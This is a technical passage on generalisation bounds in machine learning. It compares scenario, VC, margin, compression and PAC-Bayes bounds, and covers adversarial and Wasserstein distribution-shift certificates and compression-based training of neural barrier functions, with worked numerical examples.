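The problems in the survey include handwritten digits, spam emails, wine ratings, radar signals and the outcomes of computer games. For each run, Rocchetta and colleagues picked one data set at random, then at least half of its features and between 5% and 35% of its points (at most 2,000). They trained a classifier, estimated its error rate on test data and subtracted this estimate from each bound, after capping the bounds at 100%. In the main experiment, they trained 5,000 linear classifiers with ρ = 1 and β = 0.01.

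The scenario bound was the tightest in about 71% of the runs and was informative in all of them. The VC bound exceeded 100% in 41% of the runs, the compression bound in 87%, and a margin bound, which improves as the margin grows relative to the size of the data, in 98%. Scenario bounds did best on eight of the 13 data sets. The better of the VC and margin bounds did well on three (hand postures, open or closed eyes, and the age of abalones), and compression did well on two (banknotes and the MNIST digits).

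The VC bound was uninformative in every run on three data sets. Two of these contain images with hundreds of pixels. Each MNIST classifier, for example, used at least 392 pixels and at most 2,000 images, so the VC terms alone exceed 100%. Even the VC bound for separable data would be at least 91%. The third data set, whose labels come from a logical formula, has few features but also few training points (at most 210), so the VC terms add more than 50 percentage points to the training error.

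The scenario bound was informative in every experimental run, but the theory does not guarantee this, because a classifier with N support vectors has a bound of 100%.

### When the data are not separable

Rocchetta and colleagues conclude that scenario bounds are often tighter for separable data, but their evidence is indirect. Every run used the relaxed program and the bounds for non-separable data, even when the training set may have been separable. In a second experiment, they varied ρ, using linear and Gaussian kernels and 5,000 classifiers for each combination. A large ρ penalises slack heavily, so on separable data the solution approaches the one without slack. The scenario bounds were much tighter than the others with ρ = 100 and ρ = 5,000, but the VC and margin bounds were better on average with ρ = 1.

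A higher ρ usually narrows the margin and leaves fewer points inside it, although Rocchetta and colleagues point out that the number of support vectors need not fall. In the main experiment, the scenario bound did best when the test error was low, but the other bounds could be tighter when it exceeded about 20%.

The scenario bound cannot fall below the share of support vectors, however large the training set. In the non-separable case in the table, 13.4% of the points are support vectors and 5% are errors. With 50,000 points and the same shares, the scenario bound would still be above 13.4%, while the VC bound would be 12.1%. For noisy data, the VC bound therefore becomes tighter once the training set is large enough. This comparison slightly favours the VC bound, because the scenario bound also covers perturbations up to the width of the margin.

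Averages over many runs also make uninformative bounds look better on difficult problems. A bound of 100% is useless whatever the test error, but it is 95 percentage points above a test error of 5% and only 60 points above one of 40%.

With a Gaussian kernel, the VC dimension is infinite, so the VC bound no longer applies. The margin bound still applies, but it can be a poor guide for choosing a model. When Rocchetta and colleagues varied the kernel width on data from the game League of Legends, the scenario bound followed the test error much more closely than the margin bound did. The length ‖w‖ also tracked the test error closely, but larger changes in the training loss outweighed its effect on the margin bound.

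In *Stable Sample Compression Schemes*, Hanneke and Kontorovich (2020) proved a margin bound for separable data of order R²/(γ²N) + ln(1/β)/N, where R is the radius of the data and γ the margin. This improves on all earlier margin bounds for support vector machines by a logarithmic factor, and no bound of this form can have a better order. Their proof uses compression schemes in which deleting a point outside the compression set changes nothing, a property that support vectors share.

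### Why a small VC dimension does not ensure robustness

Suppose an attacker can replace x with any version in its adversarial region. The robust training error is the share of training points with at least one misclassified version. If it were close to the adversarial risk for every classifier in the class at once, an engineer could minimise it and trust the result. But this uniform convergence depends on the VC dimension of the robust losses, which may be much larger than that of the classifiers.

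An example with 100 clean points, all labelled +1, shows how much the two can differ. For every set S of 50 of these points, the class contains one classifier that labels all the clean points correctly but protects only the points in S. Each of the other 50 points has a perturbed version that this classifier, and no other in the class, labels −1. The VC dimension is only one, because labelling two points in all four ways would require two classifiers that label the first point −1, and no two classifiers in the class label the same point −1.

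Suppose the data are drawn uniformly from a set S of 50 points, which the learner does not know, and the training set contains 25 of them. The classifier for S has an adversarial risk of zero, but many other classifiers also protect all 25 training points, and the learner has no basis in the data for choosing among them. Each protects 25 of the remaining 75 points, so on average it fails to protect two thirds of the 25 points of S that are missing from the training set. Its robust training error is therefore zero, while its adversarial risk averages about one third. Versions of the example with more points produce such a gap for a training set of any given size, and the VC dimension stays at one.

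A classifier that always predicts +1 would be perfectly robust here, but it does not belong to the class. *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (Montasser, 2023) shows more generally that any class with a finite VC dimension is robustly learnable, but that some can only be learned "improperly", by a predictor from outside the class. Montasser concludes that robust learning has to go beyond minimising the training error and beyond uniform convergence.

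Compression can certify such predictors. Suppose an algorithm returns a predictor that is correct on every version of every training point, and that the algorithm could rebuild from k of the N training points. The predictor might be a majority vote among classifiers that each minimise the robust training error on a few points. The argument with k fixed positions does not depend on what counts as a failure, so the bound for separable data also applies to the adversarial risk. With N = 500 and k = 10, the bound is again 12.7%.

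Linear classifiers do not have the problem in the example if the adversarial regions are balls of the same radius r. An attack then has the same effect as moving the boundary a distance r towards the point, so the robust losses are about as simple as the classifiers.

### A margin bound under attack

In 2024, Bertolace, Gatsis and Margellos, in *Robust optimization for adversarial learning with finite sample complexity guarantees*, proved bounds for classifiers whose output changes by at most a fixed amount per unit of distance. The bounds use the Rademacher complexity of the class, which measures how well its classifiers can fit random labels. For linear classifiers and one fixed perturbation size r, combining their general theorem with their estimate of this complexity gives

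adversarial risk ≤ average surrogate loss + 2u/(r√N) + √(ln(1/β)/(2N)).

Here u is an upper limit on the length of the input vectors, each extended by a constant 1 to account for the offset b. The surrogate loss of a training point is max(0, 2 − y(w·x − b)/(vr)), where v is an upper limit on the length of the weight vector, including b. The loss is at least 1 if an attack of size r can cause the point to be misclassified. It is zero only if the point is on the correct side of the boundary and at least 2r from it.

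With u = 1, r = 0.1 and β = 10⁻⁴, the last two terms add up to 99% for 500 points, so the bound is practically useless even if every training point has zero loss. For 50,000 points they add up to 9.9%, and reducing them to 5% would take about 196,000 points. The number of features does not appear in the formula, which helps with images, but the two terms decrease slowly, in proportion to 1/√N.

Halving r doubles the second term, even though a weaker attack should be easier to withstand. This is because the formula compares the size of the inputs with the distance that the classifier has to keep from them, and a smaller distance permits more complicated behaviour. The bound for r = 0.1 also covers any weaker attack, so an engineer who fixed r in advance can keep using it. Bertolace and colleagues also prove a slightly larger bound that holds for a range of perturbation sizes at once.

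Their training method solves a linear program for linear classifiers and a second-order cone program for kernel classifiers, without generating adversarial examples. They report results comparable to those of leading methods on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs.

Lauer's *Margin theory for the scenario-based approach to robust optimization in high dimension* (2023) applies the same idea to scenario programs. Earlier work based on the VC dimension considered only whether a solution satisfies each constraint. Lauer also measures the margin by which it does so and combines this with the Rademacher complexity. The number of scenarios needed for a given reliability then does not depend explicitly on the number of decision variables, and the guarantee is the same for convex and non-convex programs in the class he studies. He also derives bounds computed after training.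 His approach lies between the binomial formula, which uses only the number of variables, and the counting method, which uses only the trained solution and its data.

### Randomised predictors and priors

PAC-Bayes bounds also depend on the trained model, but they apply to a randomised predictor. Before seeing the data, the engineer chooses a prior π, a probability distribution over the model's parameters. Training produces a second distribution q, the posterior, from which the predictor draws its parameters. The bound on the expected loss, averaged over q, is the average training loss plus a term that contains

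(KL(q‖π) + ln(1/β))/N.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(q‖π) measures how far training has moved the distribution from the prior. The bound still holds if the prior is badly chosen, but the divergence tends to be large. The counting method needs no prior and certifies the single solution that the engineer will use, whereas this bound covers the average over q, and a single draw may be worse than that average.

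In 2024, Mustafa and co-authors computed PAC-Bayes bounds on the adversarial risk of randomised neural networks. In *Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression* (2025), Sabanayagam, Tsuchida and colleagues derived the first rigorous generalisation certificates for an adversarial extension of Bayesian linear regression. Their robust posterior gives more weight to parameters with a low loss under the worst perturbation of each training input. On seven real data sets, this posterior had a lower adversarial test loss than the ordinary one. On the abalone data set, the loss was 1.218 instead of 1.254.

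These certificates also differ from the scenario bounds in that they limit an expected logarithmic loss, not the probability of failure, and are not distribution-free. Sabanayagam and colleagues assume that y is a linear function of x plus Gaussian noise. Their formula contains the noise variance and the length of the true parameter vector, and an engineer would have to know or bound both.

One term of the formula also does not shrink as data accumulate. The synthetic test by Sabanayagam and colleagues has five features, a noise variance of 1/9, a true parameter vector with a squared length of 0.5 and a prior variance of 0.01. If the inputs have an average squared length of 1 and the perturbation size is 0.1, this term alone is about 7.6. By comparison, the true parameters would have a loss of about 0.3 on clean data. Sabanayagam and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds may look conservative.

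### The problem with discrete labels

For the counting method, Campi and colleagues assume that a new point has probability zero of lying exactly on the boundary. In regression, this holds because y has a density. In classification, y takes only two values, so whether the assumption holds depends on the features. It holds if the features have a density given each label and w is not zero, because w·x then has a density too.

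Training can return w = 0 when ρ is so small that allowing slack adds less to the objective than separating the classes would. The classifier then ignores x and always predicts the more common label. Suppose 433 of 500 training points are labelled −1 and 67 are labelled +1. The optimal offset is b = 1, which puts all 433 points of the larger class exactly on the edge of the margin. The usual count includes these points as well as the 67 failures, so it is 500 and the bound is 100%, even though the classifier fails only on the smaller class.

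Campi and Garatti dealt with this case for unperturbed data in their 2021 theory of relaxed optimisation. As Rocchetta and colleagues give the rule, only the points in the smaller class count when w = 0. This gives a count of 67 in the example and, with β = 10⁻⁴, a bound of 22%.

The rule fits the earlier definition of support elements for a solution paired with its list of failures. Deleting one of the 433 points would normally change neither the classifier nor the list, while deleting one of the 67 shortens the list. But the rule does not follow from the general theorem, because the non-degeneracy condition fails. Training on the 67 points alone would produce a classifier that always predicts +1, so the support elements do not reproduce the solution.

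Campi and colleagues expect this remedy to work for perturbed data too, but they do not prove it. This is plausible, because perturbing x cannot change the prediction of a classifier that ignores x. For an upper bound judged on the training versions, an engineer could instead use the count of Wooding and colleagues, which does not need the assumption. That count would have to include enough points from the larger class to reproduce the prediction −1, which would at least double it in the example.

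Discrete features can cause the same problem even when w is not zero. Pixel intensities in the MNIST images, for example, take only whole-number values, so w·x can fall exactly on the edge of the margin with positive probability. Rocchetta and colleagues remark that the assumption generally holds when the data have a density, but a data point that includes a discrete label never has one. Their upper bounds still hold when w is not zero, because the count used in them includes every point on the edge, and overcounting does not invalidate an upper bound.

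### Choosing the sample size in advance

The number of points an a priori bound requires for a classifier depends heavily on whether the data will be separable. Suppose there are nine features, β = 10⁻⁴ and the error rate should be at most 5%. For separable data, the VC bound requires 943 points and the binomial bound just over 500. To use these figures, the engineer has to know beforehand that the data will be separable, and a few mislabelled points can make them inseparable. Without that knowledge, the general VC bound requires about 109,000 points to keep the error rate within five percentage points of the training error.

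The VC bound also holds for every classifier in the class, however the engineer finds it. The engineer can therefore stop training early, use an inexact solver, and compare any number of values of ρ without correcting β, which a bound based on the number of support vectors does not allow.

This generality also makes the VC bound loose, because the bound has to cover classifiers that training would never choose. Leroux, Marcus and Roger (2026) point out in *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* that uniform bounds over the whole parameter space are vacuous for neural networks with far more parameters than they need. The newer bounds they survey give useful guarantees by considering only the part of the parameter space that the training algorithm visits. These bounds depend on the data, so they too are less useful for planning ahead.

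## Deployment data from a different distribution

The bounds for classifiers, like those for regression, assume that new data come from the same distribution P as the training data. Engineers often cannot ensure this, since they may train on simulated data and use the solution in the real world, or the data may drift as sensors age. Campi and colleagues show that a bound on the adversarial risk also gives a bound for data from another distribution P′, if the user knows a limit on how far P′ is from P.

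The out-of-distribution risk is the probability that the solution fails on a new, unperturbed point from P′. The adversarial regions serve only to calculate the bound.

### The Wasserstein distance

The Wasserstein distance between P and P′ is the smallest average distance by which one has to move points drawn from P so that they follow P′. Suppose P describes job times on one machine and P′ describes them on a second. If every job takes 2 seconds longer on the second machine, the distance is 2 seconds. It is also 2 seconds if 99% of the jobs take the same time on both machines and 1% take 200 seconds longer on the second.

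To define the distance formally, consider random pairs (δ, δ′) in which δ follows P and δ′ follows P′. A joint distribution of such pairs is a coupling, and there are many ways to pair the points. The Wasserstein distance is

W(P, P′) = infimum, over all couplings, of the average of d(δ, δ′),

where d is the distance between two data points. The theory allows any metric d. If a data point combines several quantities, the choice of d determines how a change in one compares with a change in another.

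### From perturbed points to a new distribution

Suppose W(P, P′) is at most μ, and let the adversarial region of each point be a ball of radius R around it. Theorem 5 of Campi and colleagues states that, with probability at least 1 − β over training sets,

risk under P′ ≤ ε₊(s) + μ/R,

where s is the adversarial complexity for balls of radius R.

The proof starts with a coupling whose average distance is at most μ. (If no coupling attains the infimum, some come arbitrarily close, which leads to the same result.) By Markov's inequality, the distance exceeds R with probability at most μ/R. For example, if job times move by 2 seconds on average, at most 5% can move by more than 40 seconds, because otherwise these jobs alone would push the average above 2.

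Now suppose the solution fails on δ′. If δ′ is within R of its partner δ, then δ′ lies in the adversarial region of δ, so the solution fails on a perturbed version of δ. The probability of this is at most the adversarial risk under P. If δ′ is further away, the pair is among the share of at most μ/R that moved by more than R. For every solution, therefore,

risk under P′ ≤ adversarial risk under P + μ/R.

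The training data matter only in the last step, which replaces the unknown adversarial risk with its upper bound ε₊(s). The resulting bound holds for all distributions within μ of P at once, with confidence 1 − β, even if an opponent inspects the trained solution before choosing P′.

*Data-Driven Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs in Nonstationary Environments* (Yan, Parise and Bitar, 2022) used the same coupling argument earlier. Its guarantee covers every solution that satisfies the constraint on the whole ball around all but a chosen share of the training points. Theorem 5 instead uses the number of training points whose ball contains a violation for the one solution that training produced, and it applies even if training used only clean data.

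The extra term μ/R is the same for every solution, so differences in vulnerability appear only in the count. *Distributionally Robust PAC-Bayesian Control* (2026) also assumes a limit on the Wasserstein distance, but its penalty depends on how sharply a controller's loss responds to changes in the data. Minimising the resulting bound favours controllers with small Lipschitz constants, meaning that their loss changes little per unit of distance.

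### The convex hull of 500 points

Campi and colleagues illustrate the theorem with 500 points drawn uniformly from a disk of radius 1. The solution is the convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains all the points, and it fails on any new point outside it. Training can be written as a relaxed program that minimises the perimeter of a convex set plus a large penalty for each point's distance from the set, and both terms are convex.

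The theorem assumes that a new point has probability zero of making f equal to zero, but in this formulation the distance is zero for every point inside the set. The counting rule, taken literally, would include all 500 points. Giving points inside the hull a negative distance to its edge fixes this without changing the solution. Only the corners of the hull and the points less than R from its edge then count.

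The user can choose R. A small radius makes μ/R large, while with a large radius more training points are close enough to the edge to be counted, which raises ε₊(s). With μ = 0.001, Campi and colleagues tried 30 radii from 0.001 to 0.059. μ/R is 100% at the smallest radius and 1.7% at the largest, where the count is higher. The sum of μ/R and ε₊(s) was lowest at the twelfth radius, 0.023.

Because the error probabilities of the 30 certificates add up, Campi and colleagues gave each one β = 10⁻³/30 to keep an overall confidence of 99.9%. At the chosen radius, ε₊(s) is 16.5%, which corresponds to a count of about 44 points. If they had fixed this radius in advance and used β = 10⁻³, ε₊(s) would have been about 15.2%, so the search raised ε₊(s) by 1.3 percentage points.

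To see how loose the bound is, they constructed two shifted distributions that use the whole budget μ. The first moves all the probability in a ring at the rim of the disk onto the rim itself. This wastes part of the budget, because many points in the ring are already outside the hull. The second moves only points just inside the hull to positions just outside it, which requires knowing the trained hull. They repeated the experiment with 2,000 points and a smaller μ.

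| | 500 points, μ = 0.001 | 2,000 points, μ = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| Radii tried | 30 | 50 |
| Overall confidence | 99.9% | 99.99% |
| Best radius R | 0.023 | 0.0061 |
| ε₊(s) at that radius | 16.53% | 4.98% |
| μ/R | 4.35% | 1.64% |
| Bound on the risk under P′ | 20.88% | 6.62% |
| Actual risk, ring moved to the rim | 7.19% | 2.59% |
| Actual risk, points moved just outside the hull | 11.78% | 3.74% |

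In both experiments, the bound is about 1.8 times the higher of the two actual risks. Campi and colleagues do not claim that this shift is the worst possible, so the true gap may be smaller. They also point out that the bound must hold for every P and with high confidence, while the comparison uses one distribution and one sample.

Most of the gap comes from having to estimate the adversarial risk from 500 points. With that many points, about 5.6% of the disk lies outside the hull and another 4.4% lies inside but within 0.023 of its edge, so the adversarial risk is about 10%. If the user knew this figure exactly, the bound would be 14.3% instead of 20.9%.

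The remaining 2.5 percentage points come from the coupling argument, which in effect uses the budget μ twice. It allows every point within R of the edge to cross without using any of μ, and then applies all of μ to moves longer than R.

### A car park that works as a battery

*Adversarially and Distributionally Robust Virtual Energy Storage Systems via the Scenario Approach* (Pantazis, Mignoni and colleagues, 2025) applies the theorem to a car park where the batteries of parked electric cars together form a virtual battery. The car park's manager lets a community of prosumers, who both produce and consume electricity, store energy in the virtual battery and withdraw it later. The manager can also buy energy from a retailer or sell it back.

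The charge in the virtual battery at time step k is

b(k) = b(k − 1) + q(k) + r(k) − ℓ(k).

A contract fixes the prosumers' request q(k) in advance, and the request is positive when they store energy. The manager chooses the trade r(k) with the retailer, which is positive for a purchase. The loss ℓ(k) is the charge that departing cars take with them. The stored charge must stay between zero and a capacity c(k), which rises when cars arrive and falls when they leave. The manager wants the cheapest schedule of trades but does not know the losses and capacities in advance.

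Each scenario is the complete record of losses and capacities over the planning horizon, such as one day, so a scenario with 12 time steps contains 24 numbers. Losses at different times of the same day may depend on one another, but different records must be independent. Pantazis and colleagues consider this reasonable because departures on one day show very little correlation with those on the same weekday in later weeks. Records from consecutive days could still be dependent because they share weather or a holiday.

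The schedule includes a buffer u(k) against losses at each step. In the proofs, the schedule fails on a new day if the loss exceeds the buffer at any step, or if the planned charge exceeds the capacity.

If the schedule has to work on every training day, each buffer must be at least as large as the largest recorded loss at that step. The data then restrict two quantities per step, the buffer and the charge, so at most 24 days can be support elements in a 12-step schedule. The binomial formula with 24 in place of the number of variables gives an a priori bound of 9.1% for 500 days and β = 10⁻⁴. Planning 24 steps ahead raises the bound to 15.1%.

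Pantazis and colleagues trade safety for profit by relaxing the program with one slack variable per day and a penalty weight ρ. They also add perturbed versions of each day's data to the training set to protect against metering noise, forecasting errors or manipulated data. The more the manager distrusts the records, the larger the perturbation radius R.

### Certificates for the parking schedule

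For a given schedule, the days that count are easy to find. Each day has 24 safety margins, namely the buffer minus the loss and the capacity minus the planned charge at each step. The shortest perturbation that makes the day fail uses up the smallest margin. A day therefore counts if its smallest margin is less than R, or if one of its training versions touches or violates a limit. The certificate is again ε₊(s) + μ/R.

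Pantazis and colleagues define R as the sum of two limits, one on changes in the losses and one on changes in the capacities. This can make the extra term too small. Theorem 5 requires the adversarial region to contain every change of total length up to R, including one that affects only the losses. If the manager checks each kind of change only up to its own limit, the radius in the formula should be the smaller of the two limits. If the limits are equal, the extra term is then 2μ/R. The manager can avoid the problem by counting days using the smallest margin and the full R.

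The numerical study uses artificial data, with capacities ranging from 0.4 to 0.9 and losses drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1. About half the losses are therefore negative, which would mean that departing cars left charge behind. Training uses six versions of each scenario, perturbed with normal noise of standard deviation 0.01. For the certificates, Pantazis and colleagues set μ = 0.001, ρ = 1 and an overall confidence of 99.999%. They try 30 radii between 0.003 and 0.25 and divide the permitted probability of error equally among them.

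The schedules were tested on 10,000 scenarios from each of 40 altered distributions, made by changing the original distribution and scaling each change down until it was within μ. With 500, 1,000 and 2,000 training scenarios, the robust schedule's average failure rate stayed below its certificate. The schedule trained without perturbed versions failed much more often, exceeding the rate certified for the robust schedule with 2,000 scenarios. In a separate comparison, training on 1,000 scenarios instead of 500 lowered the failure rate considerably and raised the cost slightly.

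The bound has to hold for each of the 40 distributions, so their average failure rate is a lenient test. The highest of the 40 failure rates would be more informative, as would a test on a shift designed to exploit the trained schedule, like the one for the convex hull. The ordinary schedule's higher failure rate supports training on perturbed versions, but it does not test Theorem 5, because the ordinary schedule would have its own certificate.

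The algorithm solves the program again for each radius, so the schedule, unlike the convex hull, changes with R. If no certificate reaches the manager's target, the algorithm increases ρ or the number of scenarios and repeats the search. Dividing β among the 30 radii covers only one round, so a manager who allows up to ten rounds has to divide it among 300 certificates.

### Where could a user get μ?

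Theorem 5 assumes that the user knows μ, which researchers can calculate when they construct both distributions. Pantazis and Chong (2026), in *Data-driven Reachable Set Estimation with Tunable Adversarial and Wasserstein Distributional Guarantees*, apply the theorem to sets that should contain the state of a moving system at every time step. They trained on 1,000 simulated trajectories and tested on others with slightly different means and about 5% more spread. For this shift they used μ = 0.0243, and the failure rates stayed below the bounds. Keeping μ/R at 5% would require an R of about 0.49. They warn that the extra term can become large for very different distributions unless the user adjusts R.

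Outside a simulation, the radius can come from a limit on how fast conditions change. Yan and colleagues assume a known "variation budget", which limits the Wasserstein distance between the distributions of any two data points according to the time between them. Each training point can then have its own radius, with larger balls around older points. In their simplest result, where the user chooses from a finite list of decisions, the required number of samples does not depend on how fast the distribution drifts. Faster drift enlarges the balls, which makes the decisions more cautious and may leave none that qualify. The budget has to come from knowledge of the process.

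Pantazis and colleagues suggest calibrating μ from historical variability and validation data. A car park manager could compare departures in past years and set μ to the largest change between two years. This assumes the next change will be no larger, and requires estimating a Wasserstein distance from samples. *Conservative neural posterior estimation via distributionally robust training* (2026) adapts a theorem by Fournier and Guillin that bounds the distance between a sample and the distribution behind it. The theorem requires the distribution to have sufficiently light tails, so a certificate that relies on it is no longer distribution-free.

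Such estimates also improve slowly when each data point contains many numbers. In 24 dimensions, the distance between a sample and its distribution typically shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/24), so halving it would take nearly 17 million times as many days.

Paired measurements avoid this difficulty if an engineer can run the same case in the simulator and in reality. The pairs form a coupling, so their average distance estimates an upper limit on the Wasserstein distance. The engineer can also skip μ and estimate the share of pairs that are more than R apart, which can replace μ/R in the proof. If none of 500 independent pairs is that far apart, this share is at most 1.8% with 99.99% confidence.

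But an engineer with 500 real cases can also test the solution on them directly. If it never fails, the same calculation bounds its risk under P′ at 1.8%, without an adversarial certificate. Theorem 5 is more useful when μ comes from another source, such as a sensor's specification, or when the engineer wants to reuse one set of pairs for many solutions.

Describing the shift with two numbers can be easier to justify than describing it with a single average. *When Environments Shift* (2026) uses a short distance that every point may move and a small fraction of points that may move anywhere. Its setting is conformal prediction, which calibrates prediction regions on data kept out of training. In the proof of Theorem 5, this fraction would replace μ/R, with the short distance as R. If the engineer knows that no point moves further than R, the fraction is zero and the adversarial certificate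 alone is enough.

### What happens when μ is wrong

If μ is too high, the bound is still valid but looser than necessary, and if μ is too low, the bound may be false. The confidence parameter β does not account for this error, because it covers only the chance of drawing an unrepresentative training set. More training data would not reveal the error either, since they also come from P.

The correct bound rises in proportion to the error. For the hull of 500 points with R = 0.023, each extra 0.001 in the true distance adds 4.35 percentage points. If the true distance is 0.002 instead of 0.001, the correct bound is 25.2% instead of 20.9%. If it is 0.01, the bound at this radius is 60%, although a larger radius would then give a lower bound.

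A loose bound may still hold when μ is too low. Moving points from just inside the hull to just outside it would raise the actual risk to 20.9% only at a distance of about 0.006, six times the assumed value. But a user cannot rely on this slack, because calculating it requires knowing P.

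## Neural networks and other non-convex problems

In convex programs, the number of variables limits the number of support elements, and an engineer can find these elements by checking only the points on or beyond the boundary. Neither is true for a neural network, so Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2025), in *Data-Driven Neural Certificate Synthesis*, use a training algorithm that lets only a few data points influence the network and records which ones.

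### A network that shows a system is safe

Their networks concern systems that change state in discrete time steps, such as a motor under a fixed control law. A scenario is a whole trajectory of T steps from a randomly drawn initial state. The engineer has no model of the system and wants to show that its trajectories stay out of an unsafe region.

The network computes a number V(x) for every state x. V must be at most zero throughout the initial region and positive throughout the unsafe region. Along a trajectory it must also satisfy

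V(x(k+1)) − V(x(k)) < (v_unsafe − v_initial)/T at every step k,

where v_unsafe is the lowest value of V in the unsafe region and v_initial is its highest value in the initial region. Suppose these values are 1 and −1, and T = 100. V then rises by less than 0.02 per step, so it stays below 1 for all 100 steps and the trajectory cannot enter the unsafe region. Control engineers call V a barrier certificate. The name "barrier function" avoids confusion with the certificate that bounds its risk.

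The conditions on the two regions involve no data, and Rickard and colleagues check them on a dense set of points. They can check the condition along trajectories only for the trajectories they have. The risk is the probability that a new trajectory violates this condition.

### Why no limit on the count exists in advance

The limit on support elements in convex programs came from Helly's theorem, which applies only to convex sets. Suppose a workshop wants the earliest start time from 9:00 onwards that does not clash with any of five recorded bookings. The bookings last an hour each and fill the time from 9:00 to 14:00, so the solution is 14:00. Deleting any one booking moves the solution to the start of that booking, so all five are support elements, although the program has only one variable. With shorter bookings there could be any number of support elements. Only the last booking ends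 at 14:00, so an engineer who checked only the constraints at the boundary would miss the other four.

Gradient descent, the usual way to train a network, changes the weights in small steps that depend on the data and stops short of an exact optimum. Deleting almost any trajectory would change the final weights slightly, so by the usual definition nearly every trajectory is a support element and the bound is close to 100%. The engineer could look for a small subset that gives the same network, but 1,000 trajectories have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ subsets.

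### A bound for compression rules

Campi and Garatti (2023), in *Compression, Generalization and Learning*, developed a theory that does not involve optimisation at all. A compression rule c selects a subset c(U) from every data set U. The rule must satisfy a condition that they call preference:

if c(U) ⊆ V ⊆ U, then c(V) = c(U).

The condition is that deleting unselected points does not change the selection. A rule that selects the longest job time satisfies it, but a rule that selects the second-longest does not. From 210, 220 and 230 seconds, the second rule selects 220, but if the 230-second job is removed, it selects 210. Learning theorists call this property stability.

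Suppose the rule selects k of the N training points. For k < N, let ε(k) be the only solution between 0 and 1 of

C(N, k)(1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ᵏ = (β/N) · Σ C(m, k)(1 − ε)ᵐ⁻ᵏ, with the sum over m from k to N − 1,

and let ε(N) = 1. With probability at least 1 − β over training sets, the probability that adding a new point to the selected ones changes the selection is at most ε(k).

This equation is almost the same as the wait-and-judge equation and gives almost the same bounds, but the assumptions are much weaker. The theorem does not require convexity or non-degeneracy, and it allows ties and discrete data.

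The bound on the risk requires the training algorithm to return the same solution from the selected points as from all the data. The engineer counts the k selected points plus every unselected training point on which the solution fails. If the rule selects eight points and the solution fails on three others, the count is 11 and the risk is at most ε(11).

Paccagnan and Tirlea (2026), in *Preferent Compression Bounds Are Tight*, give a shorter proof that uses only elementary counting. They also construct, for any N and β, a rule for which the bound fails with probability arbitrarily close to β. In their simulation with N = 10 and β = 0.05, the rule selects all ten points about 95% of the time, which makes the bound 100%. In the remaining cases, the true probability is just above the bound. The rule is unusual, so the bound can still be loose for an ordinary learning algorithm.

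Other functions of the count can also give tighter bounds for some counts. In *Learning by Compression*, Garatti and Campi (2026) prove a bound that exceeds k/N by a margin of order 1/√N, while the margin of the 2023 bound can be of order √(ln N)/√N. The new bound is tighter when the count is a fixed share of a very large training set, but the 2023 bound is tighter for small counts, where its margin shrinks almost as fast as 1/N. They also show that no valid bound based only on the count can be below k/N when β is less than one half. A network whose training relies on 30% of the data therefore cannot have such a bound below 30%, however well it performs.

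Berger's bound applies when some number d limits the size of the compression set for every possible data set. It comes from solving

C(N, d) · min (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ᵐ/C(m, d) = β, with the minimum over m from d to N.

For N = 500, β = 10⁻⁴ and d = 10, this gives 5.9%, between the binomial formula's 5.1% and the compression bound's 6.3%. Berger's bound does not help with the barrier functions, because their training has no such limit d.

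### Building the compression set during training

Rickard and colleagues start from fixed initial weights and an empty compression set. The loss of a trajectory measures how badly V violates the condition along it. Training goes as follows:

1. Adjust the weights until V satisfies the conditions on the initial and unsafe regions.
2. Find the trajectories whose loss is at least as high as the highest loss in the compression set.
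3. Compare the gradients of these trajectories with the gradient of the worst trajectory in the compression set. If one of them points in a conflicting direction (their inner product is zero or negative), take a step that lowers the loss of that trajectory and add it to the compression set. If there are several, use the one with the highest loss.
4. If there is no conflict, take a step that lowers the loss of the worst trajectory already in the compression set.
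5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the lowest loss reached so far stops improving by more than a small tolerance.

A trajectory with a high loss stays out of the compression set as long as training is already moving in a direction that reduces its loss. Deleting a trajectory that never enters the set does not change any of the training steps.

Their proof overlooks when training stops. The stopping test uses the highest loss over all the trajectories, so a run on the compression set alone would take the same steps but might stop at a different point. A fixed number of steps, or a test that uses only the compression set, would avoid this.

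Training may stop while V still fails on some trajectories. A second algorithm then moves the whole compression set from the data to a running list and trains again on the remaining trajectories. It repeats this until V satisfies the condition on every remaining trajectory, and the running list becomes the final compression set. Adding a trajectory on which V fails would prolong this process and enlarge the list, so the risk is at most the probability that a new trajectory changes the compression set.

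If the final set contains k trajectories, the theorem states that with probability at least 1 − β

risk of V ≤ ε₊(k),

where ε₊ is the upper risk-bounding function from the regression example. The probability that a new trajectory enters the unsafe region has the same bound, since this cannot happen while V satisfies its conditions.

Rickard and colleagues take ε₊ from a two-sided theorem, which also requires that no single trajectory has positive probability and that the compression rule meets a further condition. An upper bound alone requires only preference. With two trajectories out of 1,000 and β = 10⁻⁵, using ε(k) instead of ε₊ would lower the bound from 2.04% to 1.96%.

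### Experiments with barrier functions

The main test system has two state variables and runs for 100 steps. Rickard and colleagues trained networks for three properties: reaching a goal region, avoiding an unsafe region, and doing both. They used 1,000 trajectories and β = 10⁻⁵, and averaged the results over five repetitions. The approximate compression set sizes in the table are derived from the reported bounds.

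| Property | Bound on the risk | Trajectories in the compression set | Computing time | Bound from a direct check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the goal | 2.6% | 4–5 | 4.4 hours | 1.1% |
| Stay safe | 4.4% | 14–15 | 2.1 hours | 1.1% |
| Both | 3.5% | 9 | 4.1 hours | 1.1% |

None of the networks failed on any of the additional test trajectories. With 1,000 trajectories, even an empty compression set would give a bound of 1.5%, so the amount of data accounts for much of each bound.

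The last column comes from a simpler method that trains no network. The engineer counts the recorded trajectories that violate the property and applies a binomial formula. If there are none, the bound ε solves (1 − ε)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁻⁵, which gives 1.1%. The text of the paper also gives this figure as 1.825%, which does not fit the formula. This method takes seconds and gives a smaller bound, so a barrier function is worth training only if the engineer needs the function itself. Rickard and colleagues want to use such functions to design controllers.

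The difference is much larger when the system is not entirely safe. A further test used a larger unsafe region, which about 1.3% of trajectories entered. A barrier function has to fail on those trajectories. The direct check gave a bound of 3.8%, but the bound for the network was 38.7%, after nine hours of computing. The network's bound corresponds to a compression set of about 305 trajectories. Only about 13 of the 1,000 should have been unsafe, so most of the set consists of safe trajectories that had influenced some round of training. A bound based on a compression set of this size could not be below about 30%.

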